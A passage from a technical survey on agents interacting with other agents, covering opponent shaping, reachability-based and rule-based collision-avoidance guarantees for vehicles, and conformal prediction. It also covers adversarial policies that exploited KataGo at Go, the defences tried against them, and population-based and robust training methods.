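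A 2025 method by Duque and colleagues, Advantage Alignment, reduces shaping to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient training. An action's advantage $A$ is how much better it is than the player's average in the same situation. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agent $i$ replaces its own advantage at time $t$ with

$$A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t,$$

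where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping and $\gamma$ gives less weight to distant events. The inner sum measures how well things have gone for the agent so far. If it is positive, the agent learns to favour actions that help the others, and if it is negative, actions that hurt them.

Suppose $\beta\gamma$ is 1 and an action loses the agent 0.1 but gives one other player 0.4. After a history worth +0.5 to the agent, the adjusted advantage is $-0.1 + 0.5\times0.4 = 0.1$, so training makes the action more likely. After a history worth −0.5, the adjusted advantage is −0.3, so training makes it less likely. The agent learns a kind of reciprocity without anyone specifying a fair bargain in advance. The method also works with more than two agents and when each agent sees only part of the situation. LAFF can't handle either case.

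LAFF's advantage is a proven limit on what a bully can earn. The shaping formula has no fairness threshold, and a shaper aiming only to raise its own payoff has good reason to bully a naive learner, as Littman and Stone's Bully did in Chicken.

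## Safety guarantees for vehicles and robots among other agents

LAFF resists a bully in Chicken by also daring in some rounds, and when both players dare, both get 0. For two real cars, that outcome is a crash, with no later rounds in which to make up the loss. Most of the guarantees so far limit an expected loss, but a robot among people needs a constraint that rules out any plan that could lead to an avoidable crash, however well the plan does on average. This constraint makes the robot keep longer gaps, travel more slowly and leave some tasks unfinished.

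### Collision avoidance as a game

Reachability analysis finds the states from which a robot can still avoid a collision. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) present it as a two-player zero-sum game in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. The state $x$ lists the positions and speeds of both agents. The robot chooses a control $a$, such as how hard to brake, and the other agent chooses $b$. The state then changes at the rate $f(x,a,b)$. A safety margin $g(x)$, such as the gap between two cars, falls below zero in a collision. The robot tries to maximize the smallest margin reached over time, and the other agent tries to minimize it.

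The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that ever occurs if both play perfectly from $x$. It is the robot's security value in a game whose payoff is the closest approach. If time moves in short steps and $x'$ is the next state,

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_a \min_b V(x')\Big\}.$$

The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the best the robot can guarantee from the next step, whichever is smaller. In continuous time, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

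$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_b \nabla V \cdot f(x,a,b) = 0.$$

The first term is how fast the value changes because less time remains. The second is how fast it changes as the state moves, when the robot does its best and the other agent gives the most damaging reply. The two cancel, so the value stays constant under perfect play. A solver starts from $V=g$ at the end of the period and works backward, never letting $V$ rise, so a collision at any moment counts, not only one at the end. Because the minimum comes after the maximum, the other agent can react instantly to whatever the robot does.

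Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The leader can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the follower at up to 4 m/s². The leader then needs 25 m to stop and the follower needs 50 m, so with instant reactions the follower can be sure of avoiding a collision only if the gap is more than 25 m. At a gap of 24 m, $V$ is negative even before either car brakes.

A safety filter uses this boundary to supervise an ordinary planner. Before each action, the filter checks the value of the state that the action could lead to. It allows the action if that value is high enough and otherwise substitutes the action that maximises the worst-case value. In the example, the filter leaves the planner's actions unchanged until the gap shrinks to 25 m, and then it brakes.

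The guarantee holds if the model of motion is accurate and both cars stay within the assumed limits. If worn brakes leave the follower with only 3 m/s², the true boundary is 42 m, and a filter that intervenes only at 25 m is too late.

### Why larger problems are hard

A standard solver stores $V$ at every point of a grid. With 31 points per dimension, a state of three numbers needs about 30,000 points, four numbers need 920,000 and six need 890 million. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, puts the practical limit at about seven dimensions. Two cars, each described by a two-dimensional position, a heading and a speed, already need eight numbers, although using relative positions can save a few.

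Robots have usually relied on tables that take minutes or hours to compute beforehand and go out of date when the wind or road surface changes. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) sped up the calculation enough to repeat it while the robot moves. On one workstation graphics processor, their program solves a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem 112 times a second and a coarse four-dimensional one 61 times a second. Raising the four-dimensional grid from 31 to 51 points per side increased the number of points sevenfold and the computing time about 13-fold, to 0.22 seconds, partly because a finer grid needs shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They have not yet tested a constantly updated filter on a robot whose surroundings change.

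### The price of the worst case

The simplest way to be less cautious is to assume that other people behave within reasonable limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, turns this assumption into rules of the road called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its starting point is that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it drive into it. The goal is a car that never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

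Their rule for following another car assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows. The follower takes $\rho$ seconds to react, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes. If $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}},$$

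or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the follower's greatest acceleration, $a_{\text{rear}}$ the least braking it promises, and $a_{\text{front}}$ the hardest braking it expects from the leader.

In this example, both cars start at 20 m/s. The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m while reacting, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The minimum gap is the sum of these two distances minus the leader's stopping distance. The last column of the table assumes that all cars are 5 m long and keep the minimum gap.

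| Hardest braking expected from the leader | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 0.8 | 3,530 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | 1,590 |
| No limit (leader could stop dead) | 65.4 m | 3.3 | 1,020 |

Allowing for the car ahead to brake at 8 instead of 4 m/s² adds 25 m of road per car and cuts the lane's capacity by more than half. Much of this effect comes from the difference in braking between the two cars: if the follower can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of only 12.8 m.

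The proof is by induction. As long as the gap is safe, the follower can drive freely. When the gap shrinks to $d$, the follower must brake after its reaction time, and the formula ensures that some space remains even if both cars stop. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies again. A car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so computation grows linearly with the number of cars, whereas a reachability grid for the whole group would grow exponentially.

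Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says the approach is attractive because it makes collision avoidance a mathematical theorem for anyone who follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the distance rules, including the one for cars that meet head-on, where both must brake. With the figures above and equal braking, two such cars must start braking when they are 131 m apart.

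The theorem does not cover a leader who brakes harder than expected. Suppose the follower keeps 15.4 m and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the cars collide after 2.2 seconds, with the follower closing at about 12 m/s (42 km/h). A follower that can also brake at 8 m/s² would still stop in time if it braked fully. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, since a higher limit covers more real drivers but slows traffic. This makes part of the safety question a public decision about which behaviour counts as reasonable.

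### Trusting a prediction only while it works

A robot that relies on fixed limits doesn't use what it can learn about a particular person. One remedy uses the quantal response formula from the section on opponent models, where $\lambda$ measures how closely a person's choices follow the payoffs the model assigns. In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed that a robot keep re-estimating $\lambda$ and treat it as a measure of confidence in its model.

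Suppose the model gives a pedestrian a payoff of 1 for walking straight on and 0 for turning to either side. The predicted probability of a left turn is less than 1% at $\lambda=5$ and one third at $\lambda=0$. If the robot initially assigns these two values equal probability and the person turns left, Bayes' rule raises the probability of $\lambda=0$ to 98%. The robot then has to leave room for a move in any direction. If the person keeps walking straight, the probability of $\lambda=5$ rises instead, and the robot can pass closer.

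The guarantee bounds the probability of a collision, and it holds only if some value of $\lambda$ describes the person reasonably well. The robot also widens its predictions only after the person moves unexpectedly, which is too late if that first unexpected step takes the person into the robot's path.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction avoids modelling how people choose. It measures how wrong a predictor has been on recorded cases and adds that much room around new predictions. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$ after $N$ recordings, the robot sorts the errors and takes the one in position

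$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

For example, a robot may have recorded 99 walks and, for each, the greatest distance between the predicted and real paths. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest of these errors as its margin, say half a metre. The error on a new walk is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the walk has a 90% chance of staying within half a metre of the prediction throughout. The robot then plans a route that is safe against every path within that margin.

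The method works with any predictor, however bad, but guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes a lot of data. For a failure rate of one in a million, $k$ exceeds $N$ unless the robot has at least 999,999 recordings. With fewer, the method returns an infinitely wide tube. Leaving the tube isn't always dangerous, since the person may have walked away from the robot.

The new walk must also come from the same source as the recordings. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that sets calibrated in one environment can become invalid in another, and widens them to allow for the difference. The robot can cause such a shift itself, because people react to how it moves. A wider tube changes how the robot drives and therefore how people walk, so the old measurements no longer apply.

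Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the measurement under each new plan until the result stops changing. They prove that this process settles if each adjustment causes a smaller one. For example, if an extra metre of room changes people's paths enough to require another half metre, and so on, the additions total 2 m. If it requires another 1.2 m, the additions keep growing. In simulations with two or three agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The coverage guarantee applies to the behaviour on which the process settles, so it doesn't protect people before then.

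*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety guarantee for every round of policy updates. If $q$ is the radius measured under the current plan, and changing the plan by $\Delta$ can shift the other agent's path by at most $\beta\Delta$, then $q+\beta\Delta$ is a safe radius for the new plan. The new plan also depends on the radius, so the method solves for both together.

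They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, a reaction that the predictor ignores, and aimed for 90% coverage. Over repeated updates of 1,000 runs each, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the target. Methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage fell to almost zero. Recalibrating without the extra term $\beta\Delta$ also failed in the early rounds.

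In a second test, one drone flew among five others, starting with a radius of 8 m. The first measurement suggested that 1.31 m was enough, but the method cut the radius only to 3.82 m because a sudden change of plan might have changed the other drones' behaviour. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 m. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so none occurred with any method, and the gain was in efficiency.

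The weak point is $\beta$, which exists only if people's reactions change gradually with the robot's behaviour. The designer also has to know or estimate it. A pedestrian who hesitates when the robot moves at one speed but runs when it moves slightly faster can violate the bound.

### Plans that share a safe first step

A robot can leave some decisions for later. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes a contingency plan as a short opening segment that is the same for every plausible future, followed by a separate branch for each. The robot must still be able to follow any of the branches when the opening segment ends.

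Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s², and will know within one second whether another driver is going to yield. It needs 12.5 m to stop. If it is 25 m from the junction, it can hold its speed for that second and still have 15 m left. If it is 20 m away, it can slow at 0.9 m/s² for that second and still be able to stop in time. A planner without branches, which must choose a single plan for both outcomes, would have to begin stopping immediately or assume that the other driver will yield.

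*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, notes that branches may separate only once the robot can tell the possibilities apart. If the driver's intention is still unclear after a second, the car that started 25 m away has another quarter of a second before it must brake. The guarantee also covers only the futures on the list, and a driver who begins to yield and then accelerates may follow none of them.

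Planning for more possible intentions takes more computing. When each branch includes the other driver's response to the robot, planning becomes a game with several versions of the opponent. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) reports a test in which going from two possible intentions to ten multiplied an earlier method's computing time by 82.8 and the new method's by 9.8. The smaller increase makes it easier to include unlikely intentions.

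### Learned safety filters

When the state has too many dimensions for a grid, a neural network can learn an approximate value function by playing the collision game against a trained adversary. This approximation loses the exact proof of safety, because the network may classify a dangerous state as safe.

Hu studies a learned filter that also uses the robot's beliefs. In the simulated test, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine places. The car updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the section on opponent modelling. The filter then accounts for every action available to any type whose probability still meets a threshold, which is 20% for pedestrian or rider, and excludes the other types. The state, including the beliefs, has 18 dimensions.

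Against an adversary trained to cause failures, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and finished its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored beliefs, it stayed safe in 77.7% and finished in 37.6%. An exact worst-case filter would never have failed from a safe starting position, so at least some of those failures probably occurred because the network had learned the harder game poorly.

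The adversary also learned to deceive the car by moving so that the car's beliefs stayed close to evenly split. This targets the method's assumption that the person's real action is always among those the filter accounts for.

Hu therefore measures how often the complete system fails. The approach builds on earlier statistical checks of learned value functions, such as those in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). If $k$ of $N$ simulated runs end badly, the true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ (here $\beta$ is the chance that the certificate is wrong), provided

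$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

Of 20,000 runs, 438 were unsafe, which gave a certified safety level of 97.34% at 99.999% confidence. The car's inference failed in 475 runs, including 338 of the 438 unsafe ones. Hu then trained a classifier to recognise starting positions where inference was likely to fail, and certified the filter only for the others. Unsafe runs fell to 107 and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The classifier excluded nearly 5% of starting positions, where the car would have to hand control to a driver or use a more cautious filter.

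Even a perfect score in 20,000 runs would certify only 99.94% safety at this level of confidence. More importantly, every run used the same adversary, so the figure applies only to that opponent in that simulator. Hu argues that milder opponents usually cause fewer failures, which is plausible, but a cleverer one could cause more.

### Acting to reveal a goal

The robots described so far wait for evidence about other people, but they can also act to create it. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies this idea to cars that probe other drivers' intentions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, tested the idea in games and cooking.

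The robot has a list of goals the person might have and predicts how someone with each goal would act. In a corridor, every goal may call for walking straight ahead, so watching the person doesn't reveal their goal, whereas at a crossroads each goal may call for a different turn. The robot scores each situation by how much the predictions differ, looks a few moves ahead, and picks actions that serve its own task while leading the person into situations with high scores.

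In hide-and-seek, the robot stepped into view so that the hider fled toward such a place, then stayed out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In trials with real robots, it took an average of 27 time steps to catch the hider. A seeker that only approached the hider took 24 steps longer, and one that searched at random took 39 steps longer. One of the researchers drove the hider using a strategy from the robot's list, so these trials don't show how well the robot would do against a hider whose strategy isn't on the list.

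In a cooking simulation, the robot and a partner took turns working on one of 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The robot began with actions common to many recipes, which left the partner to take the more revealing ones. The pair wasted 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 for three other methods.

The method assumes that the real goal is on the list and doesn't change, and it offers no safety guarantee. A hider who knew how the robot worked could turn the wrong way on purpose at the crossroads. On a road, a probing move such as edging forward to see whether a driver yields is safe only if the car can still stop when the driver doesn't. A safety filter or a contingency plan can enforce that condition.

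### Proofs and crash statistics

Manufacturers can also cite the miles their cars have driven as evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. Even a fleet with that rate has a 37% chance of having none in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet needs about 3 million hours without a fatal accident, or 90 million miles at 30 miles an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will demand machines a thousand times safer than people, which would raise the distance to 90 billion miles. Testing the rate of more common accidents takes far fewer miles. A change to the driving software could also make the earlier evidence obsolete.

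These figures describe average safety on the roads and in the conditions where the fleet drove. They include the effects of everything a proof leaves out, such as faulty sensors, software bugs and drivers who brake harder than the rules allow for. But an excellent average can hide a rare situation in which the car always crashes. A proof covers even that situation if it falls within the stated assumptions.

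Averages can also change once other people adapt. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, more of them may step out without looking, and data from miles driven before then are a poor guide to the new risk. A guarantee that covers any pedestrian behaviour within given limits doesn't depend on how often people step out, but a car that meets it may spend much of its time waiting.

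## Testing a trained agent by training opponents against it

An agent can beat every opponent it meets in a tournament and still lose to one that has prepared for it specifically. Most strong agents are neural networks that play games too large for an exact exploitability calculation, so researchers look for such an opponent by training one.

### Attacking a frozen agent

The tester freezes the agent so that it stops learning, then trains a second network whose only goal is to beat it. Because the agent's strategy $x$ no longer changes, the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem with a fixed environment. If the attacker ends up with strategy $y$, then

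$$\varepsilon(x) \ge v - u(x,y),$$

which is a lower bound of the same kind as the one from local best response. In Go, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the players take each colour equally often, so the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of games then proves that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An attacker that wins 42% proves nothing by this measure, since a copy of the agent would win half.

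A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker trained too briefly or with the wrong method. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this test on Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player game, attackers won about 0.25 units a round from Solly's later versions, which the paper treats as a lower bound on what an attacker could win. In games as small as Leduc Hold'em, Li and Huang's exact check makes such training unnecessary.

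### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best-known test of this kind targeted KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu that learned mainly by playing itself. In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo picks moves by searching ahead with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

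Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers on games against a frozen KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies and their own networks for their own moves. They began by playing early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they improved.

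The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule about when to pass.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version and found a much more fundamental weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a group of stones that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could have saved the group with straightforward moves until move 189.

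This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so it didn't win by being better at Go than KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

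### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table gives the results, with the attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the defender's in the last column.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker wins | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
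| Hand-made positions, 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, 2024 | Larger loops | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, 2024 | Larger loops | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
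| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the original attack's compute at 14%; Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's own training compute.)

KataGo's developers made the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers still won. One of them, the gift attacker, exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. Wu added examples of the new attacks to the training in early 2024. The gift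 attacker then lost all 200 of its test games, and the retrained loop attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Another attacker, which built larger loops, won 75% of games at that setting after 293 GPU-days of further training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with the roughly 41,500 GPU-days used to train KataGo.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender to beat it. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, it beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 90% of games at a lower search setting than those in the table. The defence also made KataGo weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits each, the version before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the defended one, a gap of about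 115 Elo points.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer was still vulnerable to loop attacks. Its attacker took more compute to train than the transformer, which had relatively little training, but most of that compute went into training the original attacker from which the new one started.

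Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in a network called ResTNet. They started 720 games against the original attacker from positions where a loop had already begun to form. ResTNet lost 24% of them, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. But they didn't train a new attacker against ResTNet. KataGo's first defence had also stopped the original attacker, so ResTNet may not hold up against a new one either.

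The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against attackers trained to beat them. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu calls the loop problem "still unsolved". He says hand-made examples have fixed most of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but there are too many combinations of group size, liberties and eye shape to cover them all.

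### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, both sides use the same network and make the same mistakes. If the network wrongly evaluates a looped group as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it, so the game provides little training data to correct the error. Searching further ahead helps only if the search reaches the capture, because until then it relies on the same faulty evaluation.

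An agent also gets little practice in rare positions. KataGo's training site lists about 95 million training games. A shape that arose by chance in one game in a million would have appeared in only about 95 of them, but an attacker can aim for it in every game.

The convolutional network in Ju and colleagues' test learned from a million games between strong human players and also misjudged loops, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. Wu's explanation, which covers both cases, is that loops are rare in the data and that rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups give the wrong answer for loops. Networks seem to need many variations of the exception to learn it, while people usually understand it after a few examples.

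### Training against an attacker

Adversarial reinforcement learning makes the attack part of training. In its simplest form, it repeats two updates:

$$y_k \approx \arg\min_y u(x_k,y), \qquad x_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_x u(x,y_k).$$

The attacker learns to beat the current agent, then the agent learns to beat that attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the same alternation for an adversary that distorts what the agent sees, and notes that earlier methods of this kind needed twice as many training steps.

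These updates alone don't guarantee a safe strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, they can cycle the agent through the three moves forever, as self-play can, which leaves its exploitability at 1. Keeping old attackers in the training mix helps. Tseng and colleagues' defender still had games from every earlier round in its training data, which may be why it kept beating old attackers, but this didn't prepare it for new ones. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

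When interests partly coincide, an unrestricted attacker can lower the agent's payoff by ruining the task for both. In a cooking game, for example, it could block the way to the stove. The agent learns little from this, because no real partner would do it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the attacker to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. In its experiments, ordinary adversarial training failed because of such sabotage, while the restricted version found real weaknesses and produced agents that held up better against further attacks. Like Damer and Gini's distinction between selfish and hostile opponents, the restriction offers no protection from someone who wants to ruin the task.

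### Populations of opponents

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep every strategy found so far and prepare for a mixture of them. Each round has four steps:

1. Play the existing strategies against one another to fill in a table of average payoffs.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives a probability for each strategy.
3. For each player, train a new strategy to do as well as possible against the other player's mixture.
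4. Add the new strategies to the lists and repeat.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes an exact best response in step 3, so that the randomness of training doesn't affect its comparisons. In a two-player game, if the mixture gives probability $q_j$ to the second player's strategy $y_j$, the first player adds

$$x_{\text{new}} \in \arg\max_x \sum_j q_j\,u(x,y_j).$$

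Suppose both players start with only rock on their lists. The best response is paper, so they both add it. In the game with just rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors, so they add scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new strategy beats this mix, so the process stops.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, this version of PSRO always reaches an equilibrium if the best responses are exact, but progress may come late. In the example, exploitability stayed at 1 with one or two moves on the list and fell to 0 with three. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that any version that chooses its training mixture only from the table of existing strategies can progress this slowly in the worst case. It proposes judging possible additions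 by how much they would improve the whole population against strategies outside it.

Neural networks only approximate best responses, and *DiffFP* (2025) points out that a limited training budget fills the population with half-trained strategies. PSRO, the pool-of-responses method that did so badly in one of Rudolph and colleagues' games, may then stop because the learner failed to find an attack, even though one exists.

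The process also takes a lot of computation. Adding a 51st strategy to each player's list creates 101 new pairings, or 101,000 games at 1,000 games per pairing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that playing these games was the main bottleneck. Their version skips the games and keeps only a limited number of strategies. In their tests, it was less exploitable than existing methods that also skip the games.

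League training is a looser version of the idea. DeepMind used it to train AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. The main agents train against current and past members of the league, while exploiter agents train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents face difficult opponents more often, for example in proportion to $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the agent's win rate against that opponent. An opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

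*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a related method for poker. Its agent trains against a league of strong versions of itself, a wider collection of its past versions, and hand-written players with typical human flaws. The flawed players are meant to teach it to exploit mistakes, so training against a broader population need not make it more cautious. But every game against an odd or weak opponent leaves less training time for strong ones, and league training doesn't guarantee a limit on the agent's exploitability.

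Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible defence for Go but didn't test it. PSRO would have to discover loops without prior information about them.

### Robust Markov games

An agent can also fail because the real world differs from the simulator it trained in. A Markov game is a game played over many steps, in which the players' actions in each state determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov game replaces those probabilities with a set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ of plausible ones and plans for the worst. In the two-player zero-sum case,

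$$V(s) = \max_x \min_y \min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}(s)} \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of each action in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate payoff, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma<1$ gives less weight to later payoffs. An algorithm starts with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the formula to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes make it a hundred times smaller. The resulting strategy earns at least $V$ whatever the opponent does, as long as the true probabilities are in the set.

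Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 10 if it works and −20 if it doesn't, while the usual route always gives 8. In the simulator, the shortcut works 95% of the time, for an average reward of 8.5. If the true chance could be as low as 90%, the shortcut's worst-case average is 7, so a robust agent takes the usual route. On average, it earns 0.5 less than it would with the shortcut if the simulator is right, and 1 more in the worst case.

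The formula assumes that the worst probabilities can occur in every state at once. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable but can make the agent too cautious, since a simulator is rarely wrong in the most harmful way everywhere.

In general-sum games, each player plans for the worst case while the others play their equilibrium strategies. Erim Kardeş and colleagues proved in 2011 that such equilibria exist under standard conditions. Researchers have since studied how much data an agent needs to find one. In a 2024 result by Laixi Shi and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is 100,000 for five players with ten actions each. A follow-up avoids this growth for one type of uncertainty set. The evidence is mainly theorems and small simulations.

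Modelling Go as a robust Markov game wouldn't have protected KataGo. The rules of Go are known exactly, so there is nothing to put in the uncertainty set. KataGo misestimated $V$, and a worst-case calculation using that estimate would also have been wrong.

### A testing procedure

None of these training methods makes a final attack test unnecessary for a large neural agent. The experiments above suggest the following steps:

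1. Freeze the complete system with the settings it will use in practice, then repeat the test with more and less search. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, so a single setting could have made the same defence look useless or excellent.
2. Decide what the attacker can see. If the agent's weights are public, the attacker should have them too. Keeping them secret gives limited protection, because attacks can carry over between programs. Without any retraining, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and people have since used the loop trick against several others.
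3. Set the attacker's budget in advance as a share of the agent's training compute, and record its win rate as it spends more. After a little under 1% of KataGo's compute, the run that produced the loop attacker could only just beat KataGo at a single visit per move. A test that stopped there would have missed the attack at superhuman settings.
4. Use attackers that learn in different ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which tests agents in large groups, trains two attackers with different reinforcement learning methods and adds a third that looks one step ahead. It allows 50,000 practice runs, reports the strongest attacker's result over 1,000 test runs, and calls this a lower bound. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes other options, including attackers that search ahead and a method that looks for situations the agent handles badly without training an attacker at all.
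5. Keep some attackers out of the agent's training, and start them from different points. After any repair, train new ones. Skilled people should also try, since they may notice patterns that a learning algorithm misses.
6. Choose the strongest attacker using one set of games and measure it on another. Picking the highest of several noisy scores otherwise exaggerates the result.

A report on such a test should give the attacker's access, compute and win rate at each search setting, as well as the attacks that failed and the number of games. Wang and colleagues' 72% win rate at 10 million visits came from 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. The gift attacker lost all 200 games against the repaired KataGo, so its true win rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to new attackers.

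An attacker that wins often might simply have had enough compute to become the better player, so the tester should check whether it also beats ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a person of ordinary skill would have avoided the agent's mistakes. By this standard, the defended KataGo clearly failed when it lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although that loss rate doesn't prove any exploitability under the formula above. The tester should also report how much strength the agent lost in normal play. The defended KataGo, for example, lost 66% of its games against its predecessor.

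## Language-model agents dealing with unknown counterparts

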